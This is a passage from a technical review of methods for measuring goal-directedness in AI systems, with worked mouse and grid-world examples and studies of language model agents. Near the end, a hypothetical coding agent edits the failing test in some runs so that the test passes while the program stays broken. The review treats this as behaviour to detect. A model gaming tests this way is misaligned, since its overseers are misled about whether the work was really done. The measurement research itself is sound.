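In training, B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the AI prefers B. If it always chose B, it would score 0.69 nats for patients' health, the maximum for two actions. Now suppose doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that each match the training data exactly. Under one, B would work for 80% of these patients and A for 20%. Under the other, B would work for 40% and A for 80%. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, so she can't predict which treatment it will choose, even though she knows its goal and that it pursues that goal perfectly.

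The trouble is that 60% of patients had a blood pressure of 0 in training, and nobody has seen how they respond at 1. In the worst case for B, it would fail for all of them and A would work for all of them. B's guaranteed advantage over A is therefore

P(pressure 1 and good outcome, with B) + P(pressure 1 and bad outcome, with A) − 1

which is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The observer can rule out A only if this number is above zero. In the other direction, A's guaranteed advantage over B is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8, so she can't rule out B either.

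This condition is hard to meet. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, more than half of the training patients must already have had a pressure of 1, even if B always works for such patients and A never does. With the success rates in the table, the share must exceed two-thirds. If it were 70%, B's guaranteed advantage would be 0.05, and the observer could be certain that the AI won't choose A.

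The AI may also base its choice on something it sees about the patient, such as age. Write c for what it sees, z for the value that the change imposes, and Y for the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out A in situation c if and only if some other action B satisfies

E_B[Y | c, z] · P_B(c, z) / (P_B(c, z) + 1 − P_B(z)) > (E_A[Y | c, z] · P_A(c, z) + 1 − P_A(z)) / (P_A(c, z) + 1 − P_A(z))

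The subscripts show which action produced the data. The left side is the worst average result that B could have after the change, and the right side is the best that A could have. The term 1 − P(z) appears throughout because it is the share of cases in which z had another value, and the observer doesn't know how those cases would turn out or whether they would belong to situation c.

Weaker assumptions usually make the guarantees worse. For the medical AI, Bellot and colleagues report these figures:

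| What the observer assumes | B's guaranteed advantage | A's guaranteed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, pressure fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs wrong by up to 10 percentage points | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that also counts at least 90% of good outcomes as good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of new patients have pressure 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure works differently, in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

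In the last row, the observer learns nothing from training behaviour. Bellot and colleagues prove that this holds for any system when she knows which variables will change but nothing about how they will change. Data from several environments can narrow the range, as they do when she wants to identify a utility function.

Noisy choice also weakens the conclusion. A Boltzmann agent chooses every action with a nonzero probability, so the observer can never rule one out. If B has a guaranteed advantage of 0.05 and β is 2, she could conclude only that the AI favours B at odds of at least 1.1 to 1.

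### Why recordings are not enough

To compute MEG, the observer must be able to run other policies in the environment and measure whatever the utility function depends on. MacDermott and colleagues state that observational data alone are not enough. An observer with this access doesn't need to write out a causal model or account for hidden common causes, which could otherwise reverse her conclusion.

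Suppose a doctor gives a drug to the 80% of patients who are severely ill and not to the other 20%. The drug raises the recovery rate for severe cases from 20% to 40%, and would raise the rate for mild cases from 80% to 90%. An observer has records of treatment and recovery but not of severity. In her records, 40% of treated patients recover and 80% of untreated ones do, so the drug seems harmful. Since the doctor prescribes it 80% of the time, the doctor scores 0.193 nats for patients' recovery with a negative β, as if trying to make patients worse. If the observer could assign the drug at random, she would find that it raises recovery from 32% to 50%. The score would still be 0.193 nats, but β would be positive.

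Running other policies is easy in a grid world and possible for a software agent in a test environment its developers control. It is much harder for an agent that sends emails to customers or trades on a market, because the observer would have to try random or deliberately bad policies on real people. She can use a simulator instead, but the score then depends on whether the simulated customers react as real ones would.

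## Measures that compare goal-based with mechanical descriptions

MEG compares a goal's predictions with a uniform guess, which is easy to beat. A mouse that always turns left can get the maximum score, although the rule "turn left" predicts its moves just as well without mentioning a goal. Several researchers have proposed measures that instead compare a goal with a mechanical description of the same behaviour. Unlike MEG, most of these measures also take into account the length of each description.

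### Prediction as code length

Suppose the observer wants to send a colleague the shortest possible record of the mouse's moves. They agree on a forecast beforehand and give likely moves short codewords. In the best code, a move with forecast probability p takes −log p nats. For the 80% mouse, using the cheese hypothesis as the forecast saves 0.19 nats per trial compared with a uniform forecast, and this saving is the mouse's MEG score.

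The colleague can't decode the message unless she also knows which goal the forecast assumes, and MEG leaves out the nats needed to tell her. If the mouse might want any of eight things, naming one takes log 8 = 2.08 nats. After ten trials the cheese hypothesis has saved only 1.93 nats, so the whole message is still longer than under a uniform guess. The principle of *minimum description length* is to choose the description that makes the whole message shortest. The extra length from naming the goal is the same kind of penalty that removed the score of the mouse with a favourite door in each of 100 rooms.

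A mechanical description has a length too, so the observer can compare it with the length of a goal. For example, a mouse might be in a maze of 40 squares where only one of the four moves from each square leads towards the food. A table of the right moves for the other 39 squares takes 39 × log 4 = 54 nats. Naming the square with the food takes log 40 = 3.7 nats, and someone who knows the maze and how to plan a route can work out all 39 moves from that. The goal therefore saves about 50 nats. But if the mouse can smell the food from every square, the mechanical rule "follow the scent" may be as short as the goal.

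### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this competition into a probability. They call a system a *device* when the observer describes it directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an *agent* when she describes it by the function it optimises. She starts with a set of possible devices and gives each one a prior weight. The device hypothesis as a whole then gives the observed outputs the probability

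M_d = Σ w_d · P(outputs | inputs, d)

where w_d is the weight of device d. She calculates M_g in the same way for agents, with a weight for each utility function. If she considers the two hypotheses equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The log odds equal the difference between the two code lengths. If the agent description is 3 nats shorter, the odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, in favour of an agent.

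The agents in this calculation make ε-greedy mistakes. Instead of fitting ε to the behaviour, Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1. When a system has two possible moves, one of them best, and takes the best one k times in T trials, the average probability of its moves is

1 / ((T + 1) · C(T, k))

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of T. If the 80% mouse finds the cheese in eight trials out of ten, its moves take log(11 × 45) = 6.20 nats. A uniform guess takes 6.93, so the goal saves 0.73 nats. A mouse with the same record would save 1.93 nats under MEG, because MEG uses the noise level that turned out to fit best. The difference of 1.20 nats is the price of not knowing ε in advance. Averaging therefore removes the upward bias that comes from fitting β to a short recording.

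When only two moves are available, this formula gives the same result for a mouse that always avoids the cheese as for one that always finds it, because an ε of 1 describes a system that never takes the best action. In this case the measure, like the unsigned MEG score, does not distinguish between a goal and its opposite.

### The grid world with four balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter steers a triangle around the grid, and the program calculates whether an agent or a device better describes its path. The agent hypothesis gives equal weight to four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the program solves the Markov decision process to find the best moves from every square.

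A device in this world reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it: a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 possible situations, and there are 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, fixed rules for responding to them. The program starts by giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 in every situation, then updates these probabilities as the triangle moves. After the triangle has made the same move n times in the same situation, the program predicts that move again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 4).

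The code lengths, in nats, were:

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout path gives higher odds, about 98,000 to 1, even though the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed. To reach that balloon, it had to get through a difficult part of the grid, and a system that only reacts to the square in front of it would be unlikely to get through. The odds depend on both how well the system performs and how much evidence the path provides, just as a long task can give a higher MEG score than a short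 one.

Both the goal of avoiding walls and the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" describe the path of the wall-following triangle, and Orseau and colleagues think the behaviour no longer looks agentic once the rule is given. They report a penalty of 17.2 nats for the agent description, although the two code lengths differ by 25.5 nats. Either figure counts strongly against that description. However, the experiment showed only that the triangle wasn't trying to reach a balloon. It didn't test whether the triangle was trying to avoid walls, because that wasn't one of the four goals.

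A system with one fixed goal would rarely follow the path that switches between balloons. Under that assumption, the agent description of the path takes 92.1 nats, compared with 64.5 for the device description. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the goal change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, which shortens the agent description to 30.3 nats. When a system never changes its goal, allowing for switches adds at most log(t + 1) nats to the description, or 4.6 after 100 steps.

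For the random path, the program assigns a 92% probability to the triangle being a device. Yet both descriptions take more nats than a uniform guess, which would take 100 × log 4 = 138.6, and the device description is only the less bad of the two. For the circling path, a uniform guess also beats the agent description (34.7 nats against 37.5), but the device description is far better than both. The probability of an agent doesn't show whether the device description beats a uniform guess, so an evaluator should also report the code lengths of both descriptions and of the uniform guess.

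The same calculation puts the ordinary cheese-seeking mouse close to the border between agents and devices. Suppose the mouse finds the cheese in all 20 trials, with the cheese on each side ten times, and the observer considers four goals. The agent description takes log 4 + log 21 = 4.43 nats. A device that learns separately what to do when the smell comes from the left and from the right takes 2 × log 11 = 4.80 nats. The odds are 1.4 to 1 in favour of an agent, and they rise to 6.4 to 1 after 100 such trials. But if the observer describes the mouse's moves as "towards the smell" and "away from it", the device has only one habit to learn, so its description takes log 21 = 3.04 nats. The odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of a device, regardless of the number of trials.

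Caspar Oesterheld also combined the intentional stance with Bayes' theorem, in a 2016 paper on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. MacDermott and colleagues note that Oesterheld doesn't consider specific models of behaviour, so the paper doesn't describe how an imperfect agent would act.

### Allowing every possible program

A grid world with 24 situations is a small test, and an observer may not want to choose the set of devices by hand. Orseau and colleagues suggest including every device that a computer program can describe. Under the *Solomonoff prior*, a program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. If some program predicts the system well, the mixture soon predicts nearly as well, because it encodes the system's behavior using at most ℓ more bits than that program does.

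This broad definition of devices limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent description. Suppose a planning program is 500 bits long. Attaching it to any goal produces a device whose description is about 500 bits longer than the goal alone. The agent description can therefore never gain more than about 500 bits over the device description, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues call the program that turns agents into devices an *interpreter*.

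A limit of 500 bits still allows odds of 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1, so it wouldn't matter in practice. But the limit depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in instruction for planning, the interpreter might take only a few bits, and then no system could look much more like an agent than like a device. Nor could a deterministic system look much more like a device than like an agent, because Armstrong and Mindermann's trick of rewarding exactly what a system does turns any deterministic device into an agent with only a few extra instructions.

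Penalizing computing time widens the difference between the two descriptions. A chess program that searches every possible continuation is short but would take far too long to run. A *speed prior* gives less weight to programs that need more time, so it penalizes a mechanical description with such a planner attached. The agent description avoids this penalty because the observer works out the best actions as part of the method. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything might then look like an agent, and suggest counting the length of the utility function twice to compensate, so that a goal that takes 20 bits to describe would count as 40. They give the factor of two only as an example, and their experiments use neither the Solomonoff prior nor the speed prior.

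### Kosoy's measure

The mathematician and AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, defines agency as a difference between two complexities. A system counts as agentic if its goal is simple but no simple policy achieves that goal as well as the system does. Write K for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something, U for a utility function and M for a description of the system's prior beliefs. The measure is

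g(π) = max over U and M of ( min K(π′) − K(U, M) )

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that would do at least as well as π at U, given those beliefs. Strictly, the outer maximum is a supremum, since no single pair need reach it.

A variant replaces the simplest equally good policy with a measure of how rare such policies are:

g′(π) = max over U and M of ( log₂(1/P) − K(U, M) )

Here P is the probability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well as π, where simpler policies are more likely to be drawn. Kosoy slightly prefers the first version because she knows more about its properties. She leaves open whether the two versions always agree up to a constant.

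The variant is easy to calculate for the mouse if we simplify it. Assume that the mouse has correct beliefs and that there are four possible policies, all equally likely: go towards the cheese, go away from it, always go left and always go right. Only one of them always finds the cheese, so P is 1/4 and the rarity is 2 bits. If the observer considers two goals, cheese or no cheese, naming one takes 1 bit and the score is 1 bit. If she also considers wanting to be on the left or on the right, naming a goal takes 2 bits and the score is zero. The table compares this simplified score with MEG, which is also in bits here:

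| | MEG, two goals | Rarity minus complexity, two goals | MEG, four goals | Rarity minus complexity, four goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | 0 |

With four goals, MEG gives both mice the top score. Under the other measure neither mouse gets any credit, because naming the right goal is as much work as naming the policy. The negative number means that a goal would be a worse description than the policy itself. (With every computable utility function available, the observer could instead choose a very simple one, and the score would be close to zero.)

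The measures differ even more over many trials. A mouse that finds the cheese 100 times in a row has a total MEG score of 100 bits, or 69 nats. The simplified version of Kosoy's measure still gives it at most 1 bit, because there are only four policies to choose from. MEG grows with the evidence, whereas Kosoy's measure is a property of the policy and doesn't change when the mouse is observed for longer.

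Kosoy suggests reading g as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. No computable policy can score much more than its own complexity, so a simple reflex always gets a low score, even if it reliably achieves something. A utility function that merely rewards what the policy does can't produce a high score either, because it is about as complex as the policy. This is how Kosoy answers Armstrong and Mindermann. Her definition also considers only policies that maximise a utility function, which excludes the mouse that hates cheese and plans as badly as possible.

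A short program that searched every possible game would play Go at least as well as the network from the first section if it had unlimited time, and K ignores time. The network's score for winning can therefore be no higher than the length of that program minus the complexity of the goal, even though the network has a vast list of weights and its goal takes only a few words to state. Kosoy acknowledges that her measure inherits such problems from the idealised theory she starts from, and expects that a usable version will need a measure of complexity that takes computing resources into account, as the speed prior does.

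Kosoy also hopes that a system's goal will be easier to identify when its score is high. She conjectured that if one ideal policy is optimal for two utility functions, those functions must agree locally, apart from their scale and zero point. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true. She doesn't expect to find a unique utility function for a system with a low score, such as a rock, because there is no canonical way to assign one.

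*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* applies a similar idea to people. It defines an agent's *telos* as the complexity of its behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function corresponding to it. It warns that perhaps no utility function describes human decisions much more simply than a list of evolved adaptations does. People would then have little telos, even though we can always construct a utility function that fits their behaviour.

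### Comparing ways of producing a policy

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid program lengths altogether. They ask whether a policy looks more like one that someone chose at random or one that someone optimised for a random goal. They consider three ways of producing policies:

- uniform policy sampling, which picks any policy at random
- uniform reward sampling, which gives every state or move a random reward and then finds a policy that is optimal or nearly so
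- uniform sparsity sampling, which does the same but gives rewards to only some of the states or moves

The score is the policy's probability under a more goal-directed method divided by its probability under a less goal-directed one. Sparse rewards represent simple goals, since a few rewards need a shorter description than one for every state.

In the two-tunnel example from the section on the Boltzmann model, the left tunnel leads to one bowl of food and the right tunnel to three. A policy specifies which tunnel the mouse takes and which of the three bowls it would choose on the right, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 policies. Uniform policy sampling gives each a probability of 1/6. If the bowls have random rewards, each is the best of the four with probability 1/4. A policy that takes the right tunnel and picks a particular bowl is therefore optimal with probability 1/4. A policy that takes the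 left tunnel is optimal with probability only 1/12, because its choice of bowl on the right must also be the best of those three. Dividing these probabilities by 1/6 gives scores of 1.5 for going right and 0.5 for going left.

These scores reflect how many goals a policy would serve. A mouse that likes only the left-hand bowl and always goes to it scores as less goal-directed than a policy chosen at random, while MEG would give it 0.69 nats for the goal of reaching that bowl. Xu and Rivera's measure can help someone who doesn't know a system's goal and worries about systems that keep their options open, but it isn't a good test for an unusual goal.

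Counting policies like this is impossible in larger environments, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If each method supplies half of the examples and the classifier assigns probability p to the more goal-directed method, the score is p/(1 − p). For the mouse that goes right, a perfect classifier would assign a probability of 0.6, which again gives a score of 1.5.

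They first trained classifiers on 10,000 randomly generated decision processes, each with ten states and four actions. In every state, one action left the system where it was. The most useful feature for classification was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, and the second was how many other states it could reach from the states it visited. Policies that moved around and kept more states within reach were more likely to come from optimisation, as earlier theoretical work on power-seeking had predicted. But the classifiers couldn't reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. When the transitions had less structure, even optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so there was little pattern for a classifier to detect.

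The results in Taxi, a larger environment in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, were inconclusive. The classifiers recognised policies from their own training methods. However, when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the scores stayed about the same, although a measure of goal-directedness should have fallen. They warn against giving much weight to either the good or the bad results, because there is no agreed set of correct answers to test against.

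Their last experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 2023 language model. They trained copies of it on mathematics problems with feedback on every token (a small unit of text), on ten tokens per sequence, or on only one. A classifier that used the models' internal activations ranked the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, then the ten-token models, then the ones with full feedback, even when the models had trained on a different set of mathematics problems.

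This shows that the training method leaves a detectable trace. It doesn't show that the sparsely trained models pursue goals more than the others do, which Xu and Rivera didn't measure. They present the two kinds of feedback only as analogous to sparse and dense rewards. Feedback on one token of a solution is only loosely like a reward for reaching one state in a maze, because the model still learns to predict a token rather than to bring anything about.

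Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more general objection to looking inside a system for its goals. Different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways, and a single system may have several ways of pursuing it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This result is a reason not to assume that every goal leaves a common signature, but it doesn't directly test Xu and Rivera's method, which reads activations rather than raw weights and looks for a kind of training rather than a particular task. Rajcic and Søgaard also grant that their classifiers may have been unsuited to the problem.

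### Goals and beliefs without a noise model

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents, as all of these measures assume. They describe a system only by how its outputs depend on its past inputs and outputs. They look for a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment together with a condition for success, in which the system's policy is the best possible. The best policy is the one most likely to succeed at least once, at any step. The environment needn't resemble the real one, because it represents what the observer takes the system to believe.

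Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind. For example, if success is impossible, every policy is equally good. To exclude such trivial cases, one could require that the system's policy be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that all deterministic policies, and only those, can meet this condition. A random policy can't, because if it is optimal, so is every deterministic policy it mixes. For a deterministic policy, the observer can always imagine an environment in which any departure from it makes success impossible.

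A rock and a chess program that never varies its moves both pass this test. The 80% mouse fails because it sometimes turns away from the cheese. Without a noise model, the observer can call the mouse's policy optimal only if she treats these mistakes as indifference, supposing that both moves are equally good at that point.

The framework does clarify how beliefs and goals depend on each other. Suppose a system's first step succeeds 90% of the time and takes it to room X, where action A would succeed again. If the first step fails, the system goes to room Y, where only action B succeeds. The system can't tell the rooms apart. If its goal is to succeed at least once, it should always choose B, because in room X it has already succeeded. An observer who ignores the goal might think the system wrongly believes it is in room Y. McGregor and colleagues prove that the observer can consistently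 update the beliefs she attributes to an optimal system if she also assumes, at each step, that it hasn't yet succeeded. They call this *value-laden filtering*.

Acting randomly can also help an agent with limited memory. Suppose a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off at each exit with probability one half, he has a one-in-four chance of taking the right one, which is the best he can do. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) uses a version of this puzzle to show that a random policy can be uniquely optimal among systems without memory. Some behaviour that a Boltzmann model treats as error may therefore be a sensible response to limited memory.

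McGregor and colleagues say their work calls into question whether anyone can, even in principle, separate agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues try to. The theorem rules out any test based only on whether some goal explains the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out comparing code lengths, because an environment that punishes every departure from a policy takes about as long to describe as the policy. McGregor and colleagues list the lack of any such comparison as a limitation of their framework. The framework can identify which goals and beliefs are consistent with the behaviour, but not which are more natural or useful. It also can't determine when the intentional stance works better than a physical description, which is the question Dennett's account depends on.

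Their argument still affects how to read the numbers from the grid world. A goal and a mechanism can both be true descriptions of the same triangle. The 92% for the random path and the near certainty for the straight one therefore show which set of descriptions better predicted the triangle's path, and by how much, when the observer gave both sets equal weight. They are not the probability that the triangle belongs to one of two natural kinds. Virgo's earlier work with Martin Biehl also treats agency as an interpretation, but there the observer interprets a machine's internal states as beliefs about a hidden world.

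### Whether the measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. If attributing a goal is just a useful way of predicting a system, several attributions may work equally well, and a score describes how well the observer's model fits the system rather than a property of the system alone. They accept that such measures may still be useful if researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings.

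The grid world gives their argument some support. For the triangle that changes balloons, the agent description is better by 34 nats if the goal can switch, but the device description is better by 28 nats if the goal is fixed. Two observers who make different assumptions about the goal could therefore watch the same path, calculate correctly and reach opposite conclusions with great confidence.

However, the path can help settle this disagreement. The observers can combine both models in a mixture with equal weights, which adds at most log 2 = 0.69 nats to the code length of the better one. The model with switching predicts the moves better by 62 nats, so nobody has to decide in advance whether agents may change their minds. The same method works for choosing between Boltzmann and ε-greedy noise, or between two lists of goals, as long as all the models predict the same record of moves.

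Once the observers have stated the two sets of descriptions and their weights, the predictive gain is objective in the sense that anyone who calculates it will get the same number. Getting a different number requires openly changing an assumption. This is a weaker kind of objectivity than that of measuring a rock's mass, which doesn't require a list of hypotheses about the rock. But it is enough to show that a claim such as "this goal predicts the system's moves better than any of these reflexes" is true or false regardless of what the observer would like to believe.

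The data can't determine which programming language should measure simplicity, how heavily to penalize computing time, or where the system ends and its environment begins. These choices matter more in some cases than in others. The cheese-seeking mouse changed from a probable agent to a probable device when the observer described its turns relative to the smell, but the odds never exceeded about 6 to 1 in either direction. For the wall-follower, the device description was 25.5 nats shorter, so changing the prior alone would reverse the verdict only if the new prior made an agent more than 100 billion times as likely as a device. An evaluator can repeat the calculation under several reasonable sets of assumptions and report the range to show how much these choices affect her result.

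Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put AI systems into realistic simulations with other agents and observe them over time. They suggest looking at features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without first specifying a goal. Simulations would supply the varied situations that every measure in this section needs. But to judge whether a system persisted, an observer has to say what it persisted in and how often a system with no goal would have done the same.

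## Measuring goal-directedness in language model agents

A language model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes text, and the program carries out any commands in the text and returns the results to the model as new input. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a MEG score for such an agent. But researchers have fitted Boltzmann models to language models' choices, and have used other methods to test how far these systems pursue the goals they are given.

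### Why the score does not transfer directly

Treating every token the model writes as an action, which is the obvious approach, can give a high score to a model that only repeats itself. A model that chooses from 100,000 tokens and always gives the same 100-token reply would score 100 × log(100,000) ≈ 1,151 nats for the goal of writing that reply, much like the typewriter with the stuck key.

MacDermott and colleagues rule out this utility function by leaving the system's actions out of the targets. The baseline is still a problem, because an agent gets a high score for anything that random actions would almost never achieve.

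Suppose an evaluator asks whether an agent wants customers to thank it. Choosing tokens uniformly at random produces gibberish, and perhaps one such text in 10¹⁰⁰ would earn thanks. Suppose also that the agent doesn't care about thanks, but 10% of customers thank it anyway because it writes polite English. Its score for wanting thanks is 22.7 nats, nearly all of which comes from its ability to write English. That is about 33 times the score of a mouse that always gets the cheese.

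Many different texts can also produce the same action. An agent can delete a file with dozens of different commands, so the red and blue bus problem of near-duplicate options recurs on a much larger scale.

The calculation is also too large for language models. Solving the soft Bellman equation requires a value for every action in every state, which is easy to compute for a grid of 40 squares with four moves, but a language model has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. MacDermott and colleagues accept that computing MEG may be intractable in high-dimensional settings.

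### Sampling temperature is not β

A language model gives each possible next token a number called a *logit*, and picks a token with probability proportional to exp(logit/t), where t is a setting called the sampling temperature. This is the Boltzmann formula with logits in place of utilities. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, note that 1/t would play the role of β if the logits were proportional to expected utility.

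They need not be. An agent whose logits are always highest for "left" goes left every time at a sampling temperature of zero. Its best-fitting β for wanting cheese is still zero, as it is for the mouse that always turns left.

Huang and colleagues tested how sampling temperature relates to the rationality parameter in gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They told it the colour of a ball drawn from one of two boxes and asked which box the ball came from, in 400 scenarios with 20 repetitions each. The fitted parameter was close to infinite at a temperature of 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. If it were inversely proportional to temperature, doubling the temperature from 0.5 to 1 would have halved it to about 6.6. Temperature clearly affects how sharply the model chooses, but it isn't the only factor.

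Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fitted a similar parameter to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose among insurance claims to investigate and among gambles. Each model made 300 choices at each of five sampling temperatures. For GPT-4o's gambles, the median estimate fell from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5. For Claude's gambles, it showed no clear trend (85, 56, 82, 53 and 66). Temperature may still affect Claude's choices. Helzner calculates that in the insurance task, the experiment could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 36 per unit of temperature, which is larger than GPT-4o's fall of about 25 in that task.

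The inverse temperature can also fail to distinguish between models. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) fitted a Boltzmann model to language models that repeatedly chose between options and learned from the results. It reports that under most sampling settings, nearly all the fitted values were just below 5, the maximum the fit allowed. One exception was Google's Gemini at a sampling temperature of 2, where the value fell to 0.93 and the model produced many invalid answers.

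### A workable set-up

An evaluator can avoid most of these obstacles by recording what the agent does with its tools instead of what it writes. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that fails a test. The evaluator saves the state of the computer just after the agent has read the error message. She restores that state 100 times, lets the agent continue, and sorts its next step into one of four acts. She also carries out each act herself from the same saved state to see what it leads to:

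| Act | Runs | Test passes | Program works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the faulty function | 60 | yes | yes |
| Edit the test | 30 | yes | no |
| Ask the user | 6 | no | no |
| Stop | 4 | no | no |

The agent has four possible acts, and 90% of the time it picks one of the two that make the test pass. This gives a score of 0.37 nats for the goal of passing the test, compared with 0.27 nats for the goal of producing a working program. With both outcomes as targets, the utility function that scores highest, at 0.42 nats, ranks a working program first and a broken program that passes the test second.

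These numbers still depend on how she sorts the acts. If she lists "delete the test" and "weaken the test" separately, five acts are available and three of them make the test pass. The score for the test drops to 0.23 nats and the score for the program rises to 0.38, so the two goals switch order even though the agent did the same things. She should settle the list before she sees the results, and check whether her conclusion holds under other reasonable lists.

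She can learn more by making the test file read-only and telling the agent so. An agent whose goal is to make the test pass should then switch to rewriting the function, while one that edits tests out of habit may keep trying to edit the file. She should also vary the instruction and include it among the targets, as with the robot that obeys orders to go left or right.

For a task with many decisions, the evaluator could save the state at a few important points, try each possible action from there, and let the agent finish the task. The resulting values would only approximate the ones MEG needs, because they depend on how this agent behaves later, while the soft Bellman equation assumes that later choices follow the soft-optimal policy.

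### A language model in a grid world

In a grid world the moves are few and the best ones are known, so the evaluator can skip the sorting. Arghal and colleagues used this setting in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They showed GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, a text picture of a whole grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares and six densities of walls, from an open floor to a maze without loops. The agent had ten runs on each of ten grids for every combination of size and density, for 3,000 runs in all. A run ended if the agent took one and a half times as many steps as it needed.

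The agent made more mistakes in harder grids. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 67% in the mazes. Its choices also became more random.

We can turn the last two percentages into rough MEG scores per move by treating each move as a separate choice in which all mistakes are equally bad. A maze without loops has one best move at every square. An agent that always made it would score 1.39 nats, the maximum, but one that makes it 67% of the time scores 0.38. On an open floor, two of the four moves are often equally good, which makes the goal easier to serve, so even an agent that always makes one of them scores only 0.69.

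Arghal and colleagues then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which makes a grid harder. In 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their metrics. An agent that had only learned to go right and down would have done much worse after a rotation, so this result is better evidence of a goal than the high success rate on small grids.

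The agent was less reliable when the grid contained a key, although it reached the goal in every run when it needed the key to open a door. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Only about 3% of all moves were non-optimal, and a non-optimal move chosen at random would often go towards the key too. But in another grid with two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. If we count each run as one choice between the paths, and assume that an agent indifferent to the key would take each equally often, the agent in the study scores 0.06 nats for goal-directedness towards the key.

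Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction doesn't fully override that association. An evaluator who tested only the goal in the prompt would count these detours as noise. A search over utility functions that included the key could find a small second goal, though the same moves would also be consistent with a habit of walking towards keys.

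### Why the last token is a poor guide to the policy

Arghal and colleagues estimated the agent's policy by counting how often it made each move from each square. They didn't use the probabilities the model gave to each move when it wrote its answer, though this would have taken less computation, because the model reasons in writing first. By the time it answers, it has usually chosen a move and gives it a probability near 1.

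Suppose an agent's reasoning ends in favour of the cheese in 80% of runs and against it in 20%. In each run, the final token has a probability of almost 1, so an observer who looked only at that token's probability would think the agent's choices were not random. Counting moves over many runs gives the correct policy, which matches that of the 80% mouse.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed this process in the same model by interrupting its reasoning at many points and forcing it to choose a move immediately. The probability of its final move averaged 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 during the last quarter. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through.

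Estimating the agent's policy by counting its actions makes the measured entropy too low for rarely visited squares. If the agent visits a square only once, for example, its recorded policy there looks perfectly predictable. Known-utility MEG is less affected because it depends only on the agent's average utility.

### What internal probes add

When an agent makes a bad move, its behaviour doesn't show whether it has a different goal or has misread the grid. Arghal and colleagues tried to find out with *probes*, small classifiers that predict facts from a model's internal activations. They trained a probe to predict whether each square of the grid held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. It was right about 70% of the time. Its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two squares off.

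Arghal and colleagues treated these reconstructed grids as the agent's beliefs and worked out the best moves on them. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 58% were optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many mistakes came from inaccurate beliefs about the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. The difference matters for MEG in the same way as in the example of the mouse that misread the smell.

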